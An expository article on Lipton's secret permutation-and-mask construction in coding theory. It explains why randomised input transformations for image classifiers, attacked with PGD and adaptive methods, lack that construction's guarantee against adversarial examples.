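# Random input permutation and randomised preprocessing as defences against adaptive attackers: Lipton's coding construction and why image classifiers do not inherit its guarantee

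## Random errors, adversarial errors and adversarial examples

Randomised preprocessing defends a machine-learning model by applying a freshly drawn random transformation to each input before the model processes it. The transformation might resize or crop an image, add noise or reshuffle the pixels. Defenders hope that an attacker who cannot predict the transformation cannot tailor an attack to it. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Richard Lipton proved a version of this idea in coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. He showed that a sender and a receiver who share secret random bits can scramble a transmission so that errors chosen by an opponent reach the decoder as random errors. Most randomised defences for image classifiers have no such proof, and attackers have repeatedly broken them.

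### Messages, channels and codes

A sender uses an encoder to add redundancy to a message, which is a string of bits, producing a longer string called the codeword. A channel carries the codeword to the receiver and may flip some of its bits. The receiver then uses a decoder to try to recover the message. The rate of the code is the message length divided by the codeword length, so more redundancy means a lower rate.

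How well this can work depends on whether the flips are random or chosen by an opponent. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, trace these two models to Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming. Shannon treated the channel as a random process with known probabilities. The standard example is the binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit independently with probability p, whatever the message. Hamming assumed only a limit on the number of errors, so an opponent may read the whole codeword and flip the bits that do the most harm, up to a fraction p of the codeword. Lipton (2009), in *Worst Case Complexity*, calls the random channel "dumb" and the all-powerful one a "genius".

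A simple code shows the difference. The sender sends every bit three times, and the decoder takes a majority vote in each block of three. The message 0110 becomes 000 111 111 000. If two bits flip in different blocks and the receiver gets 010 111 101 000, both damaged blocks still have a majority for the right value, and the decoder returns 0110. If both flips fall in the first block, the receiver gets 110 111 111 000. The majority in that block is now 1, so the decoder returns 1110.

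The gap grows quickly with length. With a 1,000-bit message, a 3,000-bit codeword and p = 1%, the binary symmetric channel flips about 30 bits. A block fails only if at least two of its three bits flip, which happens with probability 3p²(1−p) + p³, or about 0.0003. The receiver therefore gets 0.3 message bits wrong on average, and about three messages in four arrive intact. An adversary with the same 30 flips can place them two to a block and corrupt 15 message bits every time. Corrupting a single message bit takes only two flips.

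Better codes than this one exist for both models, but the gap between the models remains. Over the binary symmetric channel, reliable communication is possible at any rate below 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the binary entropy function. At p = 0.1 that limit is about 0.53. Against an adversary the rate has to be much lower. *What can cryptography do for coding theory?* (Smith, 2009) gives the classical guarantee as 1 − H(2p), which is about 0.28 at p = 0.1. From p = 1/4 upwards, the achievable rate against an adversary falls to zero as codewords get longer, while the binary symmetric channel still allows a rate of about 0.19 at p = 1/4. A code tuned to random errors can also fail without an adversary. Guruswami and Smith give the example of concatenated codes, which nest one code inside another. These can reach Shannon's limit efficiently when errors are independent,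 but do very badly when errors come in long bursts.

In the repetition example the adversary has to know which three bits form a block. Lipton's shared secret takes that kind of knowledge away.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to score each possible class, then picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, formally defines the attacker's task as finding, for an image x with correct label y, a perturbation δ from an allowed set such that the highest-scoring class at x + δ is not y.

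The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), determines which perturbations δ are allowed. In the most common setting it caps the L-infinity norm of δ, which is the largest change to any single value. The usual budget for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. The budget does not limit how many values change, so the attacker may alter all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. Researchers choose a budget small enough that the true label should stay the same.

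The image attacker changes every pixel slightly, whereas the adversary in the coding problem flips a limited share of the bits. A flip is the largest possible change to a bit.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to look for such a perturbation. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, it repeats one update:

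x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign( ∇L(θ, x′, y) ) )

Here x′ is the current altered image, which starts at a random point within the budget around the original x. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model with parameters θ gives the correct label y a low probability. The gradient ∇L gives, for each of the 3,072 values, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, so each step moves each value by the same small amount α. The projection Π moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. Suppose a colour value starts at 120, with α = 2 and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, and the gradient stays positive. The value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays at 128 however long the attack runs.

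Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Ideally it would count only the inputs on which no permitted perturbation succeeds, but computing that is intractable in general. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the inputs still classified correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might have caused more errors.

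The bound can be very loose. Mądry and colleagues report results for a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples, a method known as adversarial training. The same network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against a single gradient step of the full size 8/255, 50.0% against seven smaller PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. Defended models have improved since then, but the robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) still keep only 27–64% accuracy under attack at the same budget. Their clean accuracy is 82–94%, compared with about 99.4% for the best ordinary models.

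### What the attacker knows

To run PGD, an attacker needs the model's architecture and parameters to compute the gradient. A *white-box* attacker has both. A *transfer* attacker has neither, so they train a substitute model and attack that, hoping the resulting images also fool the target. A *query* attacker also lacks the gradient, but can submit images to the target and adjust the images according to the scores or labels it returns.

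These attackers differ greatly in strength. A seven-step PGD attack with full access to the 2017 network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack reduced accuracy to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0%, barely below the clean score, when computed on a copy trained only on clean images. Reporting only the last figure would make a defence look almost unaffected by attack.

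An attacker with full access to the model can still fail by using that access badly. Suppose a defence rounds each colour value to a coarse grid before classification. Almost everywhere, a tiny change in the input then leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress, even though the adversarial examples may all still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past this by replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

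For this reason, a defence has to be tested against an *adaptive attack*. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the stated threat model. If the defender then modifies the defence, the attack has to take the change into account. For a randomised defence, the attacker knows the possible transformations and their probabilities, but not the future draws. In coding theory, too, the opponent knows the code, and only the shared random bits are secret.

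They also recommend counting an image as misclassified if any one of several attacks succeeds on it. If one attack fools the classifier on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves none. AutoAttack, the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard, applies this rule. It runs four attacks in sequence, three based on gradients and one on queries, and gives each only the images on which the earlier ones failed.

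A fixed set of attacks is a useful baseline but a poor substitute for analysing the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the defenders had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still repeats a 2019 checklist, which includes using a diverse set of adaptive attacks and checking that each has converged.

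Randomised defences are especially hard to test, and RobustBench excludes them from its leaderboard. Random draws add noise to the gradients that attacks rely on, which makes standard attacks much weaker. Averaging gradients over many draws often fixes this, but not always. Robust accuracy also needs a new definition, because the classifier can give the same image different answers on different runs. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness and support proofs of it, but they object that no standard test measures it reliably.

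### Random noise is a much weaker opponent

Randomising the input is appealing because random noise has little effect on a classifier. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured robustness to both random and adversarial errors on the same models. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 94.85% on clean images to 0.0% under AutoAttack. When they instead added uniform random noise of the same maximum size, 8/255, to the images it had classified correctly, it stayed correct 97.64% of the time.

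A linear classifier explains most of this. Let the score be a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values, with every weight either +1 or −1. The attacker adds 8/255 wherever the weight is +1 and subtracts it elsewhere. Every change raises the score, so the total shift is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7. The attacker's perturbation shifts the score about 55 times as far, even though both perturbations change each colour value by the same amount.

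Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved a general version in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). To change the label, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long, in Euclidean length, as the shortest adversarial one, where d is the number of input values. The result holds for linear classifiers, and for nonlinear ones whose decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, does not curve too sharply. Their measurements on deep networks agreed closely with the formula. They also treated an intermediate case, in which the attacker picks the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. The factor is then √(d/m). An attacker left with a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one, so a defence loses much of the benefit of randomisation unless it removes nearly all of the attacker's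 control.

The effect is stronger for larger images. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attacked a standard network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found small adversarial perturbations for 94.2% of the images. On each of those images they also tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as long as the adversarial one. Only 2.5% of these images changed label under any of the random perturbations.

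Tolerance of random noise is poor evidence that a classifier is safe from adversarial attack. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show why with a linear model on CIFAR-10. If random noise with a typical length of 5.54 causes errors only 1% of the time, there must be an error at distance 0.23 from the clean image, more than twenty times closer. The neural networks they tested came close to this prediction.

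Training on noisy images does not remove the gap between accuracy under random noise and accuracy under attack either, at least at the usual perturbation size. In PRBench, a network trained with uniform noise stayed correct under such noise 99.12% of the time but had 0.05% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD. Ford and colleagues found that training with much heavier Gaussian noise increased the average distance to the nearest error, though by less than adversarial training did.

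If a defender could turn chosen perturbations into random ones, the PRBench network that lost every image to AutoAttack would keep nearly all of its correct answers without retraining. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues write in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that randomness at prediction time is commonly believed to at least make adversarial inputs harder to find, but they dispute this for attackers with full access. Lipton asked in 2009 whether his method could work outside information theory, though he had algorithms in mind, not classifiers. For image classifiers, the question is whether random preprocessing can make an attacker's chosen perturbation behave like random noise, which these classifiers tolerate much better.

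## Lipton's construction: permute the codeword, then mask it

Lipton (1994) showed in *A new approach to information theory* that a code that is good only "on average" suffices for worst-case performance, provided the channel is "feasible", meaning that it computes its errors in a realistic amount of time. In his method, the sender shuffles the bits of the codeword into a secret order, then XORs the result with a secret random string. This flips each bit where the string has a 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

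In the comments under *Worst Case Complexity*, Lipton's 2009 account of the method, Michael Mitzenmacher recalls that he and Michael Luby found the same trick independently, and that a reviewer wanted the passage cut because "everybody knew" it. Adam Smith adds that information theorists had already studied shared randomness extensively. In *Strong Codes For Weak Channels*, Lipton (2010) takes credit for the narrower idea of limiting the channel's computing power, which the basic method does not require.

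### Encoding and decoding

Let E and D be the encoder and decoder of a code that corrects random errors, and let n be the length of its codewords. The key consists of a permutation π, drawn uniformly from all orderings of the n positions, and a mask R of n uniformly random bits. The adversary knows E, D and the whole procedure, and may know the message M, but does not know the key.

The sender computes

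X = E(M)

Y = π(X) XOR R

and transmits Y. The adversary picks an error pattern N, a string with a 1 at each position to flip and at most pn ones in total. The receiver gets Y' = Y XOR N, takes off the mask, undoes the permutation and decodes:

Z = π⁻¹(Y' XOR R)

M' = D(Z)

To see what reaches the decoder, substitute for Y'. The two copies of R cancel, so Y' XOR R = π(X) XOR N. A permutation only moves bits around, so undoing it on the XOR of two strings gives the same result as undoing it on each string and then taking the XOR. Therefore

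Z = π⁻¹(π(X)) XOR π⁻¹(N) = E(M) XOR π⁻¹(N).

The decoder sees the original codeword with as many flipped bits as the adversary flipped, but in different positions. In one example run, the message is 0110, the code repeats each bit three times, and the random permutation moves the fourth bit of the codeword to first place and the eighth bit to second place.

| Step | String |
|---|---|
| Codeword X | 000 111 111 000 |
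| Permuted codeword π(X) | 110 011 001 001 |
| Mask R | 101 110 010 011 |
| Transmitted string Y | 011 101 011 010 |
| Received string Y', after the adversary flips the first two bits | 101 101 011 010 |
| Mask removed, Y' XOR R | 000 011 001 001 |
| Permutation undone, Z | 000 011 101 000 |

Without the key, two flips at the front of the codeword would have hit the same block and corrupted the first message bit. Here they land in the second and third blocks, so each block keeps its majority and the decoder returns 0110.

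### Why the errors arrive at random

The adversary might have a better way to choose N after seeing Y, so one successful run does not prove that the construction works. The proof rules out a better choice in three steps, which Smith gives in three lines of a slide.

First, Y carries no information about π. For a fixed message, X is also fixed. If the permutation is σ, the sender transmits a given string y exactly when the mask equals y XOR σ(X). The mask is equally likely to be any of the 2ⁿ strings, so this happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ, whatever σ is. The same argument shows that the one-time pad, which XORs a message with a random key used only once, hides the message perfectly.

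Second, the adversary computes N from Y, the message, the code and perhaps their own coin flips. None of these depends on π, so neither does N. Every permutation is therefore still equally likely after the adversary has chosen N.

Third, a uniformly random permutation sends a fixed pattern to a uniformly random pattern of the same weight (number of ones). If N has weight w, exactly w!(n−w)! of the n! permutations send it to any given pattern of weight w. Each such pattern therefore has probability w!(n−w)!/n!, which is one divided by the number of ways to choose w positions out of n. The adversary can therefore control only the number of flipped bits, not their final positions.

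This differs slightly from the binary symmetric channel, where the number of errors varies. But when that channel makes exactly w errors, their positions are uniform too. A code's failure rate on exactly w errors is therefore at most its overall failure rate on the channel, divided by the probability that the channel makes w errors. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the channel makes exactly 100 errors about 4% of the time, so fixing the number at 100 raises the failure rate by a factor of at most 24. This factor grows only like the square root of n, while the failure rates of good codes shrink far faster. If the adversary makes fewer than pn flips, the same argument applies with a lower p, which any sensible code for this channel also handles.

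The conversion turns adversarial errors into random errors, so the receiver can use a code that would be useless against the adversary on its own.

### Two flips against twelve bits

The repetition code is small enough that we can count every case. Its codeword has 12 bits in four blocks of three, and an adversary who can flip two bits succeeds if both are in the same block.

With the key, the two flips land on a random pair of positions. Wherever the first one lands, 11 positions remain for the second, and two of them are in the same block. The adversary therefore succeeds with probability 2/11, or about 18%, whichever two bits it flips.

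An 18% failure rate is still poor, but it comes from the code, which fails just as often when two errors fall at random. The gain is larger with longer messages. In the earlier example of 1,000 message bits and 30 flips, the adversary corrupts 15 message bits every time if there is no key. When the codeword is permuted and masked, 30 flips corrupt 0.29 message bits on average, about the same as the binary symmetric channel with p = 1%.

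Suppose the sender permutes the codeword but does not mask it. The message 1000 has the codeword 111 000 000 000, so the adversary sees three ones and nine zeros in some order. The three ones must come from the first block. If the adversary flips two of them, the majority in that block becomes 0 and the decoder returns 0000. This attack always works, even though the permutation is secret and uniformly random.

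Using the mask without the permutation is no better. The receiver removes the mask, which leaves the error pattern unchanged, so flipping the first two bits always corrupts the first message bit. The table gives the adversary's best chance of causing an error with two flips.

| Message | Permutation and mask | Permutation only | Mask only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bits equal (0000, 1111) | 2/11 | 2/11 | 1 |
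| Two ones and two zeros (such as 0110) | 2/11 | 2/5 | 1 |
| One bit differs from the rest (such as 1000) | 2/11 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the adversary sees six ones from two blocks. After it picks one of them, two of the other five come from the same block. Averaged over all 16 messages, an adversary facing only a permutation succeeds 67% of the time.

Longer codes do not reveal their blocks this plainly, but an adversary can still exploit the bit values of an unmasked codeword, for example by flipping only ones. Whatever the permutation was, every error is still on a bit that was a one after the receiver undoes it. The errors are then correlated with the message, and a code designed for the binary symmetric channel is not guaranteed to correct such errors.

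Shaltiel and Silbak (2016), in *Explicit List-Decodable Codes with Optimal Rate for Computationally Bounded Channels*, treat the permutation and the mask separately. A secret permutation randomises only errors that the adversary chose without learning anything about the permutation. It is therefore enough on its own against an *additive* channel, which fixes its error pattern before seeing the transmitted string. The mask reduces a channel that does see the string to the additive case, because the masked string is random.

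### What the key buys

The construction keeps the rate of the underlying code, since the permuted and masked codeword has the same length as the original. With a shared key, sender and receiver can therefore get as close as they like to a rate of 1 − H(p), the limit for random errors. At p = 0.1 that is about 0.53, compared with about 0.28 under the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, the classical guarantee for codes without a key. Sending a million message bits takes about 1.9 million transmitted bits at the first rate and about 3.6 million at the second. These figures exclude the key, which the two parties must exchange beforehand.

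The comparison may slightly overstate the gain, because nobody knows the best possible rate against an unrestricted adversary. A bound that McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch proved in the 1970s puts it at no more than about 0.47 for p = 0.1, so some gap certainly exists. In practice, though, nobody can currently achieve even 0.28. Codes with the Gilbert–Varshamov rate exist, but nobody has an explicit construction of them, as Shaltiel and Silbak (2022) point out in *Error Correcting Codes that Achieve BSC Capacity Against Channels that are Poly-Size Circuits*. For the binary symmetric channel, efficient codes near the limit have existed for decades.

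A shared key also removes the p = 1/4 limit on ordinary codes, so the permuted and masked code works for any p below 1/2.

Scrambling helps only to the extent that the decoder tolerates random errors better than chosen ones. For Reed–Solomon codes, which work on large symbols instead of bits, the benefit depends on the rate. *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* (Micali, Peikert and colleagues) reports an analysis of these codes by Gopalan, Lipton and Ding. At rate 1/4, their analysis raises the fraction of errors the code can handle from 37.5% to 50%, but at rates of 1/3 and above it gives no improvement over classical decoding. Each new family of codes needs its own analysis.

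### Where computing power comes in

Lipton stated his theorem for channels that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A popular explanation attributes the method's success to this limit, on the grounds that the channel would have to try all the permutations to aim its errors and cannot do so in polynomial time.

The construction is secure because searching the permutations would tell the adversary nothing, not because the search would take too long. In the twelve-bit example there are 12!, or about 479 million, permutations, which a laptop can go through easily. But for every permutation σ there is exactly one mask, Y XOR σ(X), that would have produced the string the adversary sees. All the permutations therefore fit equally well, and after trying every one the adversary knows no more than before. The proof above doesn't depend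 on computing time, so it holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Micali and colleagues make the same point about the earlier constructions, which work against unbounded channels as long as the two parties share enough secret randomness; the computational limit only reduces how much they have to share.

The computational limit matters when the sender and receiver do not have that many random bits. They can instead share a short random seed and stretch it with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. In his 2009 account, Lipton assumes such a generator from the start.

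When a seed generates the permutation and mask, an adversary with unlimited computing power could find them by search. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the codeword has 1,000 bits, carrying 531 message bits. There are 2⁶⁵⁹ combinations of seed and message but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so a wrong combination will almost never produce the string the adversary sees. The adversary could try every combination, find the one that fits, and use its permutation to aim the errors. An adversary who already knows the message has only 2¹²⁸ seeds to try.

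For efficient adversaries, Shaltiel and Silbak prove in their 2016 paper that a pseudorandom mask is as good as a random one. Suppose some adversary caused noticeably more decoding failures under a pseudorandom mask. One could then build a test for randomness out of that adversary:

1. Take a string z that is either truly random or a codeword under a pseudorandom mask.
2. Run the adversary on z and record which bits it flips.
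3. Apply those flips to the permuted codeword of a fixed message, run the decoder, and check whether it recovers the message.

If z is truly random, the flips are independent of the permutation, and decoding fails with at most a small probability ν. If decoding failed with probability above ν + ε when z is a masked codeword, the test would distinguish the two cases with an advantage above ε, which is impossible for any test that the generator fools with error ε. The test takes only as much computation as running the adversary and the decoder, so a generator that fools all polynomial-time tests protects against all polynomial-time adversaries.

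Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Weaker channels require no such assumption. In an unpublished paper, Galil, Yu, Yung and Lipton considered channels whose memory grows only with the logarithm of n. Noam Nisan had already constructed a generator and proved that computations with so little memory cannot reliably distinguish its output from random bits.

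### One key per message

Even a truly random key protects only one codeword. If the sender uses the same π and R twice, the adversary can XOR the two transmitted strings, and the masks cancel:

Y₁ XOR Y₂ = π(X₁ XOR X₂).

If the messages are 0000 and 1000, the result has three ones, which mark the positions of the first block. The adversary can then target that block in the next transmission.

Sender and receiver therefore need a fresh part of the key for every message, and both must track which part comes next. Micali and colleagues regard this as a serious practical weakness. If a message is lost and the two sides go out of sync, every later message decodes wrongly. Sending a counter with each message does not easily solve this, because the channel can corrupt the counter too.

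### Shortening the key

The full key is long because the mask takes n bits and choosing one of n! permutations takes another log₂(n!). The twelve-bit codeword needs about 41 key bits to protect 4 message bits. A 1,000-bit codeword needs about 9,530, of which 8,530 specify the permutation. At p = 0.1, that is 18 key bits per message bit.

The permutation is the easier part to shorten. Smith (2007), in *Scrambling adversarial errors using few random bits, optimal information reconciliation, and better private codes*, replaces the uniformly random permutation with one from a *t-wise independent* family, which moves any t positions as a truly random permutation would, though larger groups may show patterns. The permutation then only has to be random enough for the decoder, and Smith showed that concatenated codes still correct errors up to Shannon's limit when t is about log n. Choosing such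 a permutation takes on the order of (log n)² bits. Ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 100 bits for a 1,000-bit codeword, instead of 8,530. The argument needs no computational assumption.

The mask's n bits then limit how short the key can be. In 2009, Smith listed as an open question whether efficient codes can reach the full rate with a key much shorter than n bits and without any computational assumption.

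If efficiency does not matter, about log n shared bits are enough. This uses *list decoding*, in which the decoder returns a short list of candidate messages that includes the right one. Codes exist with rate just below 1 − H(p) for which this list has constant length, even against an unrestricted adversary. The sender computes a short authentication tag from the message and the shared key, then encodes the message and tag together. The receiver decodes to a list and keeps the candidate whose tag is valid. If the adversary can forge a tag with probability δ and the list has L entries, the receiver errs with probability at most Lδ. However, nobody knows how to do the list decoding efficiently at this rate for all p.

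### Signatures instead of a shared secret

Micali and colleagues remove the shared secret by replacing the tag with a digital signature. The sender holds a private signing key, and the receiver needs only the matching public key, which the adversary may also know. The sender appends a counter to the message, signs both, and encodes the message, counter and signature together. The receiver decodes to a list of candidates, discards those without a valid signature, and takes the remaining one with the highest counter.

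The counter is there because an adversary who cannot forge a signature may still have an old signed message. By flipping the right bits, the adversary could make that old message appear in the list next to the new one, with a valid signature. A timestamp would also work, and the receiver does not need to remember anything between messages.

This scheme corrects any fraction of errors below 1/2, which no ordinary binary code can do. Its rate is below 1 − H(p) because it is set by the efficient list-decodable code the sender uses.

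They also show why a secret is necessary above p = 1/4. By the Plotkin bound, any 2n + 1 strings of n bits include two that differ in fewer than n/2 places. Suppose the adversary sees the codeword for one message and can work out such a nearby codeword for another. The adversary flips half of the bits where the two differ, which is less than about a quarter of all the bits, and delivers a string midway between them. The receiver cannot tell which message the sender encoded and will be wrong half the time.

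To block this attack, the sender has to stop the adversary from obtaining a second valid codeword. If the sender had no secret key, the adversary could run the encoder on another message. If neither side kept any state, the adversary could reuse an old codeword. An adversary with unlimited computing power could search for a suitable midway string directly. In Lipton's scheme, the adversary does not know the permutation and mask, so cannot tell what any other message would look like once encoded with them.

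### Hiding the key inside the codeword

Guruswami and Smith went further and removed the need for the sender and receiver to arrange anything in advance. The sender draws a fresh permutation and mask for each message and includes a description of them, the key, in the codeword. Lipton called this the "obvious" idea in 2010, but added that it takes great care. The receiver has to find the key in a string that the adversary has corrupted, and the key must stay hidden from the adversary, who would otherwise aim all the errors at it.

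The construction divides the codeword into many small blocks. Most are payload blocks, which carry the permuted, masked codeword of the message. A small fraction are control blocks, which are placed at random positions and describe the permutation, the mask and their own positions. The sender encodes this description with a Reed–Solomon code, so that the receiver can recover it from only some of the control blocks. A second code protects each control block against slightly more than a fraction p of errors. Both codes can have a low rate because the control blocks take up little of the codeword.

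The receiver does not know which blocks are control blocks, so it tries to decode every block as if it were one. Payload blocks rarely pass as control blocks, because the mask makes them look random and a random block is usually far from any valid control block. After recovering the key, the receiver removes the mask, undoes the permutation and decodes as in Lipton's scheme. A fully random permutation would take too many bits to describe, so the construction depends on Smith's permutations, which have shorter descriptions.

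Against additive channels, this gives efficient codes at rates up to 1 − H(p) for every p below 1/2, with no shared secret. The adversary may choose the worst possible error pattern for the given code and message, but must do so before the sender draws the random bits.

An adversary who can read the transmitted string is harder to defend against. They may try to spot the control blocks, and they can plant fake ones so that the receiver finds several plausible keys. Guruswami and Smith handle adversaries that are polynomial-size circuits, in which the number of logic gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The control blocks must look random to the adversary, as the payload does. Because of the fakes, the receiver returns a short list of messages that very probably includes the right one.

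Above p = 1/4, a code without advance arrangements has to return a list. Guruswami and Smith prove that no such code can deliver a single correct answer at any positive rate, even against a very simple channel. The channel encodes a random message, then changes the transmitted codeword one bit at a time to bring it closer to its own codeword. The sender's random bits do not help, because the channel can draw its own and produce an equally valid codeword.

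### Codes against polynomial-size circuits

For p below 1/4, the question stayed open until 2022, when Shaltiel and Silbak constructed codes that return a single answer at rates up to 1 − H(p) against circuits of any fixed polynomial size. Together with the earlier impossibility result, this settles the best possible rate for every p except 1/4. That rate falls to about 0.19 as p approaches 1/4 from below, and is zero for every p above 1/4.

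Shaltiel and Silbak start from Guruswami and Smith's construction and remove the wrong candidates from the list. A wrong candidate comes from a wrong key, and the adversary can plant two kinds of wrong key. The first kind is related to the true key, perhaps with a few bits changed. Shaltiel and Silbak encode the control blocks so that the adversary cannot produce a related key and can plant only keys from a small set fixed in advance. The second kind is unrelated to the true key. Unscrambling the payload with it gives what is effectively a random string, and they choose the payload code so that an efficient adversary cannot bring a random string close enough to a codeword. The decoder therefore reports a failure, and the receiver drops the candidate.

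The 2022 codes need a long random string, drawn and published once, that everyone, including the adversary, may read. *Explicit Codes for Poly-Size Circuits and Functions that are Hard to Sample* (Shaltiel and Silbak, 2023) removes the string but relies on an unproved, though standard, assumption from complexity theory. Some such assumption is necessary, because an explicit code of this kind would imply that certain problems have no small circuits, which nobody knows how to prove.

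In all these codes since Guruswami and Smith's, the sender and receiver need more computing time than the adversary has. For example, if the adversary is a circuit of size n³, encoding and decoding take time proportional to a higher power of n. Silbak and Wichs (2024) consider this a significant limitation in *Detecting and Correcting Computationally Bounded Errors*, since anyone with enough computing power to run the code also has enough to find errors that defeat it.

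### Public randomness

Silbak and Wichs therefore look for codes that run in a fixed amount of time and withstand every polynomial-time adversary. They succeed when the codeword consists of large symbols instead of bits. For any fraction of errors p below 1/2, their codes reach a rate close to 1 − p, while the classical limit for unrestricted adversaries is 1 − 2p. At p = 0.3, the rate is close to 0.7, compared with a classical limit of 0.4. The sender and receiver arrange nothing in advance, and the result assumes only that one-way functions exist.

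A simple version, which detects errors without correcting them, needs no secret. The sender picks a random seed r, which selects a hash function h that maps the whole message M to a short fingerprint h(M). Finding two messages with the same fingerprint is hard. The sender splits M into pieces and sends each piece together with r and h(M) as one symbol. The receiver reassembles the message, recomputes the fingerprint, and checks that every symbol carries the same seed and the correct fingerprint. If even one symbol gets through unchanged, it still carries the original seed and fingerprint. To change the message unnoticed, an adversary must then find a second message with the same fingerprint, which is infeasible even for someone who knows r.

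Binary codes are harder to construct, because a single bit has no room for a fingerprint. In *Transparent Error Correcting in a Computationally Bounded World*, Grossman, Holmgren and Yogev constructed the first binary codes in which sender and receiver share only a public random seed. The codes required a hash function with properties so strong that they could justify it only in an idealised model, where the hash function behaves like a truly random one. In *Binary Codes for Error Detection and Correction in a Computationally Bounded World*, Silbak and Wichs (2025) needed only learning with errors, the standard assumption that noisy linear equations are hard to solve. Their proof covers only adversaries who choose the message before seeing the seed. For adversaries who see the seed first, they had to assume that a new hash function is secure.

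*Binary Codes for Computationally Bounded Errors Under Standard Crypto Assumptions* (Lu, Silbak and Wichs, October 2025) closed that gap. Its code corrects any fraction of errors below 1/4, even when the adversary sees the seed before choosing the message and the errors. The proof needs only one of several standard cryptographic assumptions, such as learning with errors.

The remaining weakness of these binary codes is their low rate. They return a single answer by decoding to a list and checking a hash, so their rate can't exceed that of the best efficient list-decodable codes. Near p = 1/4, Silbak and Wichs put that rate at about 0.037, while the limit for random errors is about 0.19. Lipton's construction reaches rates close to 0.19 with efficient decoders, but it needs a fresh shared secret for every message.

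## Which parts of the guarantee a classifier lacks

Lipton ended *Worst Case Complexity* by asking whether the method could be "used beyond information theory". His example was an algorithm that relies on an error-correcting code and loses its worst-case guarantee if that code withstands only polynomial-time adversaries. Lipton did not know whether the algorithm would still work against a "reasonable" adversary. He also asked whether one could build a similar theory for algorithms in general.

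One reader replied with a rough counterpart from complexity theory, a result by Impagliazzo and Levin. For certain problems, an algorithm that does well on one particular distribution of random inputs yields one that does well on every distribution a computer can sample efficiently. The reader added that the result has no practical use, because the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the programs involved.

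The discrete logarithm problem in cryptography is a more practical example. Given a prime p, a base g and a number h = gˣ mod p, the task is to find x. Someone who can solve this only for random h can also solve it for an h that an opponent picked. They multiply h by gʳ for a random r, which produces a uniformly random instance with the answer x + r, then solve that instance and subtract r. This works because an algebraic rule determines how the answer changes when the input changes. Nobody has such a rule for photographs. It would have to make any image look random and still let the defender recover the label.

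### An image defence against Lipton's conditions

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie, Zhang and colleagues resize a 299 × 299 ImageNet image to a random size of up to 330 × 330. They then place it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame, fill the rest with zeros and pass the result to an ordinary network without retraining the network. On clean photographs that four networks had all classified correctly, accuracy with the random steps was between 97.3% and 99.3%. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

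The table compares this defence with what Lipton's proof needs.

| Lipton's proof needs | Random resizing and padding |
|---|---|
| The sender applies the key before the attack | No: the attacker alters a plain image, and the random draw comes later |
| A mask hides the codeword from the attacker | No: the attacker sees every pixel |
| The attacker does not know the key when choosing the errors | Yes: even the defender does not know the draw in advance |
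| Every error pattern of a given weight is equally likely at the decoder | No: there are 12,528 possible outcomes, and all of them roughly preserve the perturbation's shape |
| The decoder undoes the permutation | No: the network classifies the transformed image as it is |
| The decoder copes with random errors | Mostly: ordinary classifiers tolerate small random noise |

Xie and colleagues base their argument on the fact that the attacker does not know the specific transformation when computing the perturbation, but this secrecy was not enough to protect their defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes an attack that reduced the defence's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% without knowledge of the draws.

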